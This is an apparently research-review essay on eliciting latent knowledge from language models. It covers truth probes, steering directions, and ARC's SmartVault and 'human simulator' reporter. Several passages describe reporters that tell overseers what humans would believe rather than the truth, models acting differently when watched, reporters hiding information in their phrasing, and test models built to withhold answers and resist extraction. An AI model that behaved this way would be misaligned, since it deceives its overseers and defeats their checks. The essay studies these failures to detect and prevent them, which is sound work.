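Schouten and colleagues instead looked at what follows from a statement. One of their prompts contains the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere and the question of whether its shortest period of daylight is in December or June. A probe then estimates the probability that "June" is the correct answer. On such prompts, a logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7B, trained without premises, gave answers an average probability of about 50% when there was no premise. Adding a premise raised the average to 78% for answers it supported and lowered it to 24% for answers it contradicted.

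Replacing the premise with random characters shifted the probe's output about as much, on average, as the real premise did. Training the probe on prompts that included premises roughly halved the effect of the random characters. A belief about New York shouldn't depend on random characters, so the probe fails the coherence standard here, whether the fault lies with the probe or with the model.

They then shifted Llama-2-13B's activations at the end of each premise towards "false" in layers 8 to 14, by the distance between the average activations for true and false statements. The probability of answers that the premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of answers that the premises contradicted rose.

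The opposite effects suggest that the model combined the premise's position along the direction with the logical relation between the sentences, which is how a belief ought to work. If later words had simply copied that position, both kinds of answer would have moved towards "false". But Schouten and colleagues measured the effects with the same direction they had used for the edit. The result is therefore evidence that the direction plays a part in the model's inferences, but not that those inferences determine what the model writes.

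### Probing and steering favour different directions

Researchers often steer a model along the direction of their best probe. This can be a mistake, as we can see from the earlier example, where a statement with truth τ and length s has the activations (τ + s, s). The best probe for truth subtracts the second activation from the first. Suppose later layers compute truth the same way and read length from the second activation.

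Adding the probe's direction, (1, −1), raises the truth value that later layers compute by 2, but also lowers the length by 1. Adding (2, 0), which lies along the difference of means, raises the truth value by 2 without changing the length. The difference of means is therefore the better direction for steering, even though the network computes the truth value exactly as the probe does.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a series of directions proportional to

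(Σ + λI)⁻¹θ,

where θ is the difference of means, Σ describes how activations vary among texts with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, the direction is that of θ. Smaller values correct more strongly for features such as length. To make the comparison fair, they chose the strength of each push so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

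The best probes detected truthfulness and positive reviews with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means. On TruthfulQA, steering along the best probe's direction favoured true answers over false ones only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the difference of means. With reviews, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, but this seems to be largely because the researchers probed and steered on different texts.

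A weak effect from steering along a probe's direction is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use what the probe reads. A strong effect from steering along the difference of means also doesn't show that the model uses everything the best probe reads.

The same study shows why comparisons with random directions matter. Sadeghi and Becker asked the models 4,000 factual questions, allowing "I don't know" as an answer, and sampled five further answers to each. Among the questions that a model never got right, they called an error confident if at least four of the five samples repeated it, and uncertain if at most two did. They then steered the models towards "unknown". The table gives the percentage-point increase in "I don't know" answers.

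| Model | Uncertain errors | Uncertain errors, random direction | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen | 30 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma | 18 | 1 | 2 |

Steering in the chosen direction clearly has more effect than steering in a random one, but even random steering makes the models give up some of their uncertain answers. For other errors, at least one of the sampled answers was correct. Steering in the chosen direction corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these errors in the three models, while random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%.

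### Separate directions for knowing and saying

Xiros and colleagues tried to separate what a model knows from what it expresses. They used 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which lacked necessary information or contained a contradiction. For each model, they trained two linear probes on activations from its written response. The "knowledge" probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and the "verbalization" probe predicted whether the response treated it as solvable.

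In one example, the task was to count the licence plates with two different letters, but the problem also required the two letters to be the same. Llama-3.1-8B calculated an answer anyway. The knowledge probe classified the problem as unsolvable, while the verbalization probe correctly predicted that the model would treat it as solvable.

The table gives results for four of the seven models. The two "flipped" columns show how often only one probe changed its verdict on an unsolvable problem when the prompt added that the problem was very likely unsolvable.

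| Model | Knowledge AUROC | Verbalization AUROC | Cosine similarity | Only knowledge flipped | Only verbalization flipped | Did steering change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 13% | 36% | no |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 9% | 30% | yes |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 10% | 27% | yes |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 8% | 55% | no |

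Xiros and colleagues conclude that the hint mainly changes what models say about a problem, not their internal understanding of it. But how they trained the probes explains at least part of this pattern. They trained each probe on responses to all the prompts together. A problem's solvability doesn't depend on the prompt, so the knowledge probe was trained to ignore the prompt. The verbalization probe was trained to match the response, which the hint often changed.

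Steering the Qwen models along the directions made them declare more of the unsolvable problems unsolvable. In Qwen3-4B, however, it also made the model call up to about 80% of the solvable problems unsolvable, compared with 1% before. Xiros and colleagues fixed this by steering only at words where the knowledge probe indicated an unsolvable problem. This makes the model more useful, but it is not good evidence that the model uses its own knowledge. The probe's output now determines when to steer, so the probe supplies some of the discrimination between solvable and unsolvable problems that the model had failed to show.

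In the Llama and Gemma models, steering moved the activations as intended but had no detectable effect on how often they declared problems unsolvable. Xiros and colleagues suggest that neither direction is causally important for that decision in these models. If so, the information that the licence-plate problem was unsolvable could be decoded from Llama-3.1-8B's activations, but there is no evidence that it could influence the model's answer.

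The failure to steer doesn't prove this, because Xiros and colleagues steered along the directions of their trained probes, a method that Sadeghi and Becker found works poorly for truthfulness. Repeating the experiment with difference-of-means directions would be a fairer test.

### Belief and behaviour across contexts

Friedman and Duede think that even a successful intervention leaves out much of what distinguishes belief from other states. They give the example of acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. Someone planning a budget may assume that a repair will cost the highest price quoted without believing it. Acceptances guide action, apply to many subjects and have to be fairly consistent, so they could meet most of the standards Herrmann and Levinstein set.

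A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same when only the practical stakes change, while an acceptance can vary with the stakes. To tell them apart, we have to vary both the evidence and the stakes and see what the system does. Training a probe on a list of true and false sentences doesn't involve varying either one or observing how the system responds.

Schouten and colleagues found this difficulty in practice when they compared two versions of the language model OLMo, one of them further trained to follow instructions. The truth directions in the later layers of the instruction-trained version depended more on whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. They suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent as true what it has been told, even against its own assessment. The model might have changed its belief, or it might only be accepting the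 premise for the conversation.

Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem about fragmented beliefs, which guide someone in some situations but not in others. For example, a person may be able to dial a friend's number but not recite it. A probe that works on one kind of prompt can't show whether the model would have the same belief in other situations.

Friedman and Duede support their case with an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Biologists first studied the fish's responses by applying signals to the whole body. They realised that prey produce much more localised signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they applied localised signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede conclude that research on language models should likewise start from behaviour,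 varying the prompts, the tools available and the earlier conversation.

Goldstein and Levinstein, philosophers who identify beliefs with internal representations, reply that we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but "perfect internal access" to the models. Herrmann and Levinstein add that the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on language models. Economists can measure a person's beliefs by paying for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not want it.

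The claim that there is little behaviour to observe has become much weaker. As Friedman and Duede note, models now search the web, write code and send emails. The better reply is that behaviour can mislead. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model might act differently when it detects that someone is watching. Even without acting differently, a human simulator would pass every behavioural test on plans that its owner could check.

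The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Herrmann and Levinstein's use standard already concerns behaviour and their uniformity standard already requires a variety of contexts. An experiment could satisfy both by intervening on one direction in many contexts. Suppose that moving a model's activations towards "the diamond is gone" made it warn the owner, advise against insuring the vault's contents and send a guard to search the building. Suppose also that the activations' position along this direction changed with the evidence but not with the size of the reward for finding the diamond safe. These results would be far better evidence of belief than any probe's accuracy, and better evidence than a change in the single word "True".

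## What a reporter must extract to elicit knowledge

After researchers find a state that works like a belief, a reporter still has to turn it into answers. In an appendix to their report, Christiano and colleagues list what they look for before concluding that a reporter has omitted something the model knew, and the list includes much more than decodable information.

### ARC's criteria for knowledge

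Suppose a model answers "the diamond is safe" when "the diamond is gone" would be the better answer. Christiano and colleagues describe seven features that together strongly suggest the model knew better:

- The question is unambiguously about something in the real world.
- The two answers are very different.
- The fact in question has observable effects, which people roughly understand.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly in cases where people can tell what happened.
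- The fact matters to the model's task, so that a different fact would call for a different output.
- Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and this correlation causes the model to achieve a lower loss.
- On this particular input, the model's output has a much lower loss than it would have if "safe" were the better answer, and the same feature explains why.

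Requiring a correlation that lowers the loss excludes much of what a probe can decode. For example, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on strings containing a letter that was irrelevant to the task, and a probe could still decode that letter.

The last item applies the same idea to a single case. Suppose the predictor forecasts a hidden theft and assigns 90% probability to the dull glint of a fake diamond. The glint is dull, so the surprise is 0.15 bits. It would have been 3.3 bits if the real diamond had still been there and the glint had been bright.

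This comparison is harder to make when the theft leaves no trace in the footage. If a thief puts a picture of the room in front of the camera, the camera shows a diamond whether or not the real one is gone, and the predictor's loss is the same either way. But without the picture, the camera would have shown the theft. The predictor therefore clearly meets the criterion for "someone has tampered with the camera", but it meets the criterion for "the diamond is gone" only if the alternative we imagine is one without the picture. Christiano and colleagues refer to "some kind of counterfactual" but don't specify which one.

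The criteria overlap with Dretske's conditions for belief and knowledge, but are looser in some respects and stricter in others.

| | Dretske | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Link between state and fact | certainty, given the channel conditions | robust correlation |
| Singling out the fact | the state must digitalize it | a feature must track it, but may carry other information too |
| Role of the state | learning makes it a cause of behaviour because of what it indicates | its correlation with the fact lowers the loss |
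| This occasion | the information causes or sustains the belief | the same feature lowers the loss on this input |
| Error | beliefs can be false | no condition |
| Language | no condition, so frogs and rats can know things | the model understands how people use the words |

Christiano and colleagues don't claim that the seven features are necessary for knowledge, and they allow that a model might have all of them and still not seem to know. They think a rough list is enough for now because every proposal they have examined fails in cases where nobody would doubt what the model knows. They would regard it as significant progress if researchers had to argue about whether a model "really" knew something.

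### Two reporters that both read real information

A test of decodability can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, because the human simulator also uses information in the predictor's activations, such as the predicted video. If it simulates people perfectly, its "yes" guarantees that a person watching the video would think the diamond is safe. Even by Dretske's strict definition, the answer then carries information, but about what the person would think rather than about the diamond.

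Requiring that the predictor use the information doesn't necessarily exclude the human simulator either. A predictor that has learned about people may represent what a viewer will think and use this to predict what the guards will do. Christiano and colleagues recognise that a reporter could reuse the predictor's model of people instead of building its own. Such a reporter might meet the requirement by reading a state that the predictor has computed and relies on, but it would report what a viewer will think even though the owner asked about the diamond.

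Eliciting knowledge takes more than finding information in a model's activations. We also have to ask whether the reporter's answer comes from the model's state, whether the model uses that state, what the state represents, and what the reporter does when the model is wrong.

### The answer has to come from the model's state

A very capable reporter attached to a weak predictor could recover the camera view and the planned actions from the predictor's activations, then infer on its own that a thief will take the diamond. The warning would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the predictor had also inferred the theft.

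One check is to withhold the activations from the reporter. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) does this for methods in which the reporter is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. On some tasks, the reporter did not seem to need the activations, because it could get the answer from the other model's input. Success on such a task is no evidence that a description reveals anything about the other model's state. It also doesn't show that the reporter ignored the activations, since it could have gotten the same answer from either source.

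Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which cover 197 proposals from a contest in early 2022, include several versions of this idea. Unlike the human simulator, the direct translator gives different answers for a safe plan and a hidden theft that have the same predicted video.

A bad reporter can make its answers vary without making them true. A person who knew the odds would give each of the 940 SmartVault plans with reassuring videos a 4.3% chance of theft. The reporter could seed a random number generator with the predictor's activations and answer "gone" for about 40 of them. Its answers would depend on the predictor's state, and it would report about the right number of thefts, but on average fewer than two of its 40 warnings would be correct.

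### The model has to use that state

Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, imagines a go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall, then corrects its course. It also records all its sensor data on a hard drive, but the recordings don't affect how it drives. A reporter that read the hard drive could describe every bend in the track.

Flint's test freezes the world as a go-kart enters a right-hand bend and replaces the bend with a left-hand one. A go-kart that plans its turns with a camera does worse than if it had approached a left-hand bend from the start, because it has partly committed to turning right. The go-kart with the hard drive behaves exactly as it would have without the swap. The drop in performance measures how far a system has committed to the world being a certain way. ARC's criterion for a particular input is similar, since a predictor that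 has committed to a dull glint does badly if the glint is bright.

Flint isn't satisfied with this test because it implies that there was no knowledge aboard a ship that sank before anyone used the map its crew had drawn. For a reporter, we can avoid this problem by asking whether the model would use the state in some situation, not whether it already has. The crew would use the map if they had to sail back along the coast, whereas the go-kart has no way to read its hard drive.

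Interventions can test whether the predictor uses a piece of information, but a reporter may be able to pass such a test without reporting what the predictor knows. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Abram Demski considers using the reporter to define the interventions. An experimenter would change the predictor's state so that the reporter's answer switches from "safe" to "gone", rerun the rest of the computation, and check whether the reporter's other answers are still plausible.

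The Alignment Research Center describes a bad reporter that would pass. It reads one fixed place in the predictor's state and simulates a human as long as that place looks normal. If someone alters it, the reporter interprets the change as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates how a human would answer if that were true. Demski describes much the same trick and points out that it looks suspicious, because the reporter reads the same place whatever the question.

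The trick works because the test checks only the reporter's answers. A better test would also check the predictor's output on plans where the diamond's absence should change the footage. A note that the predictor's later layers ignore would not change the footage.

Such tests are easiest if each fact has a fixed location, but a predictor may not store facts that way. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a predictor that keeps a list of claims in some internal language. Where it stores a fact might depend on what else it detected and in what order, so a probe on fixed activations could read the diamond's location in one plan and something unrelated in the next.

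### The content has to be right where labels run out

Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that feedback on answers cannot guarantee an honest reporter. They consider an evaluator who rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess, which is always right during training but wrong in some other situations. In training, reporting the truth and predicting the evaluator's guess therefore earn the same reward. A training method that doesn't favor one equally rewarded agent over another may produce either an honest reporter or one that predicts the evaluator's guess.

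If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in all situations simulates the evaluator. This happens in the SmartVault, for example, when labellers trust a video that hides a theft.

The theorem covers only methods that judge agents by their behaviour, and it doesn't show that training usually goes wrong. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of networks' internals, to provide feedback. But training a probe on activations doesn't avoid the problem by itself, because a probe that tracks the diamond and one that tracks the camera's picture can both fit the labels for plans with accurate videos.

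Something besides the labels has to favour the right content, and ARC's contest shows how difficult this is. One proposal starts from a thief who covers the camera with a screen showing the diamond. His first attempt takes one second, and each later one takes half as long as the last. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody watching can notice it. The direct translator gives very similar answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator abruptly switches from saying the diamond is "gone" to saying it is "safe".

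This suggests penalising reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little. But the predictor might store its conclusions as sentences, in which case inserting "not" would barely change its state while greatly changing what that state represents. The penalty would then apply to the direct translator.

Another proposal rewards a reporter if its answers help a second AI system guess the predictor's activations, in the hope that true answers help the most. But the reporter could hide information about the activations in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Its answers might then have high mutual information with the activations and still be false.

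When they wrote their report, Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a reporter's answers put the diamond in the room after 10 minutes and also after 11. If the reporter is a direct translator, the answers might agree because two of the predictor's neurons, one for each time, are strongly connected. If it is a human simulator, they would agree because it searched for a story that people would find consistent.

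They could not define a "reason" precisely, so this is a direction for research and not yet a method. But it is promising because it resembles Dretske's view that what a state means depends on how it came to play its role, as well as on which cases it matches.

### The reporter has to follow the model into error

If the predictor wrongly believes that the diamond is safe, a reporter of its beliefs has to answer "safe". Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own model of the world. In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly call a player offside and the referee repeats the call, the decision is honest but not truthful. A referee who wrongly suspects the linesmen of taking bribes and so overrules a correct call is also honest.

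Under ARC's statement of the problem, a solution must never give an answer that the model unambiguously knows is worse than another, but it need not be right about things the model has got wrong.

This requirement allows a test that accuracy scores can't provide. Suppose a hidden theft always leaves behind a fake with a dull glint, which people watching the video don't notice, and the predictor forecasts that glint exactly when it expects a theft. The forecast then shows whether the predictor expects a theft, without relying on the reporter.

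| Situation | Predictor's forecast | Reporter of its beliefs | Perfect theft detector | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft that the predictor foresees | dull | gone | gone | safe |
| Theft that the predictor misses | bright | safe | gone | safe |
| False alarm | dull | gone | safe | safe |
| Safe plan, no alarm | bright | safe | safe | safe |

When the predictor misses a theft, a reporter of its beliefs gives a different answer from a perfect detector but the same answer as the human simulator. If the predictor foresees the theft, the reporter agrees with the detector and differs from the simulator. False alarms are the most useful cases because only a reporter of the predictor's beliefs answers "gone", although that answer lowers its score on an ordinary accuracy measure.

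A probe can even be too accurate to be a faithful report of the predictor's beliefs. If the predictor misses 12 of the 40 hidden thefts and raises 8 false alarms, a faithful report of its beliefs is right about 980 of the 1,000 plans. A probe that is right about 995 must differ from those beliefs on at least 15 plans. It would be better at detecting theft, but its extra accuracy would have to come from something other than the predictor's beliefs.

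A real forecast is less conclusive than this invented one, since the predictor might expect a dull glint because of dust. Researchers would need to identify several consequences of a theft, such as a lighter pedestal, and check that the reporter's errors agree with all of them. The test also needs a predictor that makes mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, if an agent is sufficiently capable and its observations settle a question, its answer is honest if and only if it is true.

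Under Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty, an honest SmartVault predictor that put the chance of theft at 40% would still report "safe", because that is its best guess. They acknowledge that one could ask for a probability instead, and the diamond's owner should do so.

### Ontology mismatch

The error test assumes that the predictor has some belief about the diamond. Friedl and colleagues likewise assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables. This sets aside what Christiano and colleagues call ontology mismatch, where the predictor represents the world in different terms than people do.

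Their most precise example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

In ARC's version, the people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They explain changes in these counts by supposing that there are objects, such as those of type D, which have a size of five and move diagonally. The predictor has no variable for Ds. It assigns probabilities to complete histories of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with the observed counts, and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

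A D is really a glider, a particular pattern of five live cells. The direct translator finds the probability of a D at some place and time by adding up the probabilities of all the histories with that pattern there. Suppose three histories remain, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and last contain the pattern at that place and time. The direct translator answers 70%. If all three histories produce the same counts, and people who saw those counts would be 95% sure of a D, the human simulator answers 95%.

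Whether the predictor knows about the D depends on the account of knowledge. The pattern of cells affects what the predictor expects to happen nearby, so it seems to meet ARC's criteria, and ARC treats the direct translator's answer as clearly correct. But nothing in the predictor singles out Ds. On Dretske's view, it has the information only in analog form, like someone who glances into a room of 28 people without counting them. ARC's verdict is more useful to the owner of a diamond, because a predictor that represents only carbon atoms could still have worked out exactly where they will go.

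The translation may be very long because the direct translator has to store the whole pattern for each kind of object. People's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly as the patterns get larger, so with large enough objects, the human simulator can be both simpler and faster than the direct translator. Training that favours simple or fast reporters would then favour the human simulator.

Some contest entries tried to get around this by training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, so that each translation needs only a small change from the last. The Alignment Research Center replies that a predictor might acquire a completely new way of predicting. For example, a predictor that reasons about gliders might begin to reason about cells as well and average the two forecasts. Translating from cells would take a large addition to the reporter, and simulating a human might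 take a smaller one. The resulting reporter could translate when the predictor reasons about gliders and simulate a human when the predictor reasons about cells.

Some human concepts may have no exact translation in a model's terms. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and a predictor that represents viruses. Suppose ten guests fall ill with flu after a party. Christiano and colleagues think the correct answer is that miasma was present, because something real lies behind the pattern that people call miasma. If a poisoner caused the illness, the correct answer is that there was no miasma. But Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a wrong answer as a clear failure, because the concept is too vague.

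How long a reporter's computation takes is a poor guide to whether it is translating what the predictor knows or inferring something new. Searching a grid for a pattern of a million cells takes a long time, but it is still translation because it only checks what the predictor has already worked out. If the predictor's activations contain an encrypted message that the predictor can't read, and the reporter's weights contain the key, the reporter may decrypt the message in an instant even though the predictor never knew its contents.

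A more useful test is whether the reporter adds facts or reasoning that the predictor lacked. If the predictor has worked out the grid up to time 30 and the reporter applies the rules until time 1,000, the answer comes from the reporter's own inference. Demski similarly argues that a reporter needs to tell us about a plan's consequences only if the predictor already knows them, but finds it unclear how to specify the amount of reasoning a translator may do without adding new logical knowledge.

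The error test helps with some of these cases. Suppose the predictor has learned a wrong rule for when dead cells come alive. A translator will report Ds wherever they appear in the predictor's mistaken histories, while a reporter that applies the correct rule itself will be right where the predictor is wrong.

The test doesn't detect a reporter that reasons from the predictor's conclusions. If the reporter subtracts the guard's arrival time from the lift's, its answer will inherit any error in either time, even if the predictor never compared them. The owner then gets an answer that follows from what the predictor knows, which may be just as valuable as what the predictor knows but isn't the same thing.

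### When correct information is enough

One objection is that the four requirements distract from the practical question of whether the reporter's warnings are correct. A smoke alarm is useful even though it knows nothing about fire. Similarly, the owner of a vault wants to prevent thefts and may not care who knows about them.

Demski reaches a version of this view from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which someone knows p if p is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. Demski interprets the last two conditions as conditional probabilities rather than imagined interventions, because interventions give the wrong result. For example, someone who sees the first domino in a row fall knows that the last one will fall, but would still expect it to fall if an intervention secretly held it up.

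When stated as conditional probabilities, the two conditions amount to a high correlation between belief and fact. We can't directly check whether p is true or what the predictor believes, so Demski argues that we can trust the reporter if and only if its statement of a fact correlates highly with the fact itself.

Christiano and colleagues also rely on information alone in some of their practical advice. If they had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, they would train many different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. Suppose five reporters err independently, each missing 30% of hidden thefts and raising false alarms for 5% of safe plans. All five would miss the same theft only 0.24% of the time, and the group would reject about 23% of safe plans, which may be acceptable. But reporters trained in similar ways rarely fail independently, and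 five human simulators would miss all 40 hidden thefts.

This view is right when the owner can measure the reporter's errors on cases like those it will be used on. If a probe is 95% accurate on every kind of plan, a "gone" reading is strong evidence of a theft, whether or not the predictor believes there will be one. If a detector trained only on the videos and planned actions did equally well, the owner would not need the predictor's activations.

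The view is much weaker when nobody can label the cases that matter. Demski warns that a high correlation during training is not the same as a high correlation once the system is in use. A correlation measured on thefts that people understand doesn't show what will happen with other thefts. If the predictor relies on the state that the reporter reads, there is some reason to expect the correlation to last. Were the state to stop tracking thefts, the predictor's forecasts of glints and pedestals would get worse, and further training would tend to correct it. A correlation that the predictor doesn't use has no such support. (Nor does a state that tracks thefts with no effect on anything the predictor has to predict.)

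Searching for plans makes the probe's misses more dangerous. A probe that catches 95% of hidden thefts lets 2 of the 40 through, along with 855 safe plans. If the system picked at random among these 857, the owner would lose the diamond about once in 430 times. But the SmartVault picks a plan whose video people would rate highly. If a staged picture of the diamond looks slightly better than a real one, the system may choose one of the two thefts every time.

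A reporter of the predictor's beliefs can also be fooled, because the search may find thefts that the predictor fails to foresee. But such plans exploit errors in the predictor's model of the world, which its developers have strong reason to correct. Plans that fool only the probe can succeed even when the predictor foresees the theft.

A separate detector also can't show why a system failed to warn of a theft, even if the detector is correct. If the system answered "safe" because its predictor missed the theft, the developers need a better predictor. If the predictor had predicted the theft, they need a better reporter, and improving the predictor might only help the system find thefts that are harder to notice.

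## Reporters tested on models known to hold an answer

No one can score a reporter on the hidden thefts that matter most, because no one can label them. Researchers can instead build a smaller version of the problem. They take a model that has an answer it doesn't give, train a reporter without showing it that answer, and check whether the reporter recovers it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can score the reporter on cases left out of its training.

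How much these experiments show depends on how they establish that the model has the answer. The best evidence is that the model gives the answer, or acts on it, in some other setting. If the only evidence is that a probe can pick the answer out, the experiment relies on the sufficiency claim without testing it. A reporter can also recover the answer without meeting all four requirements for eliciting knowledge: reading the model's own state, reading a state the model uses, getting the content right where no labels are available, and reporting the model's answer even when it is wrong.

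### Models that err for Bob

Mallen and colleagues built their "quirky" models for this purpose. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, making 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly if the prompt named Alice and to make a particular mistake if it named Bob. For example, the first digit of Bob's sums is one too high, so for Bob the model should reject 27 + 45 = 72 and accept 27 + 45 = 82.

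The correct answers for Alice show that the model can work out the answer, but it might not do so when the prompt names Bob. The probes test whether it does. In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob. The easy questions correspond to the SmartVault plans that people can label, and the hard ones to the hidden thefts.

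They scored each probe by the share of a performance gap it recovered,

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is 0.53, the average score of a probe trained on Bob's answers at ranking true answers above false ones. A probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts averaged 0.87, which is the ceiling. The best probe reached 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from floor to ceiling.

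| Probe | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Difference of means | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| Difference of means, corrected for other variation | 60% |
| CCS | 54% |
| Top principal component | 54% |

CCS and the top principal component need no labels, so they can also train on the hard questions and on Bob's prompts. Doing so lowered their scores to 15% and 36%, respectively, though the extra data should have helped. When Mallen and colleagues tested only the change from Alice to Bob, without the change in difficulty, the best probe recovered 89%. These results come from fairly early layers. In later layers, the probes' outputs sometimes matched Bob's answers instead.

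A model can sometimes produce Bob's answer without working out the right one. It presumably has to find a sum before it can add one to the first digit. But another set of questions asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never", so the model could give that answer without comparing the sentences. The best probe still recovered 86% of the gap on these questions, against 81% for addition, so the right answer was no harder to decode when the model didn't need it to produce Bob's.

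Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and tested them in Alice's. These probes did not simply switch to the correct answers the model was giving there. If Bob's mistakes can still be decoded while the model answers correctly for Alice, then the correct answer can't count as the model's belief just because it can be decoded in both settings.

This experiment is one of the best available tests of whether a probe remains correct beyond its labelled examples. It gives weaker evidence about whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Interventions along the difference of means changed the models' answers much more than interventions along the other directions, but the effect was small in the middle layers, where the probes generalised best. The experiment also does not test whether a probe gives the model's answer when the model is mistaken, because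 probes are scored against the correct answer even on questions the model would get wrong for Alice.

Quirky models may also be easier to probe than the systems that worry ARC. A name in the prompt switches them between two ways of answering, and researchers train the probes on the truthful one. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might instead rely on a single mechanism that doesn't track the truth but matches it on every question people can check. A human simulator works this way, and experiments on quirky models don't test for it.

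*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) sets three stricter conditions for test models. A model should withhold an answer when it thinks its overseer doesn't know the answer and comply otherwise, it should resist attempts to extract the answer, and it should still know more than the overseer after training. A model that errs whenever it sees "Bob" fails the first condition, because its errors depend on the name rather than on what it thinks the overseer knows.

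### Facts that a model never states

Quirky models give the hidden answer whenever the prompt names Alice. By contrast, in Gekhman and colleagues' most striking cases, the model never produced the correct answer, and the evidence that it had the answer was a probe's ranking of candidate answers.

One of their examples illustrates such a ranking with the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. In this case the model, Gemma-2-9B, did occasionally produce a correct answer. For each answer, the table gives the model's probability of producing it, its probability of outputting "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, and the probe's output.

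| Answer | Correct? | Producing it | Saying "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so by Gekhman and colleagues' definition the model knows this fact perfectly. But the probe gives "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, and "Volvo" only 8%. A person who thought every candidate more likely wrong than right would not believe any of them. The model's own verdicts don't help, since it is as likely to say "True" to the wrong answer "BMW Group" as to "Volvo Buses".

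Asking the model to check an answer gave the best output-based score in every comparison. The probe's advantage over this score was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so much of the knowledge that seems hidden in Llama can be drawn out by asking it to check an answer. Since the probe never trained on the tested facts, this is a fair test of whether it finds information beyond what its training labels supplied. Gekhman and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so they did not test whether the model uses this information. They also scored the probe against the truth, so they did not test whether it follows the model's beliefs when the model is wrong. They acknowledge that they did not check related facts, though knowing that Paris is the capital of France may require knowing that Paris is in France.

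A model may also fail to give an answer because of a fault at the last step. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether conclusions followed from premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did not follow, but the model answered "YES" every time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 when tested on forms of argument it had not been trained on.

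A language model gives every possible next token a score. Let m be the score for "YES" minus the score for "NO". If the model is restricted to these two tokens, it outputs "YES" whenever m is above zero. In Qwen3-0.6B, m was above zero for every question, but it tended to be higher when the conclusion was valid, and it separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Suppose m is 3.5 for a valid conclusion and 2.4 for an invalid one, so both get a "YES". If we require m to exceed 2.93, roughly the threshold that Villuri and colleagues fitted, the invalid one gets a "NO". Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

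Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The average of m fell from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, its ranking of the questions stayed largely the same, and accuracy rose to 82%. This is much better evidence of knowledge than a probe's ranking alone, because the information guides the model's answers under a slightly different prompt.

Larger models in the same family needed no such help.

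| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when choosing "YES" or "NO" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
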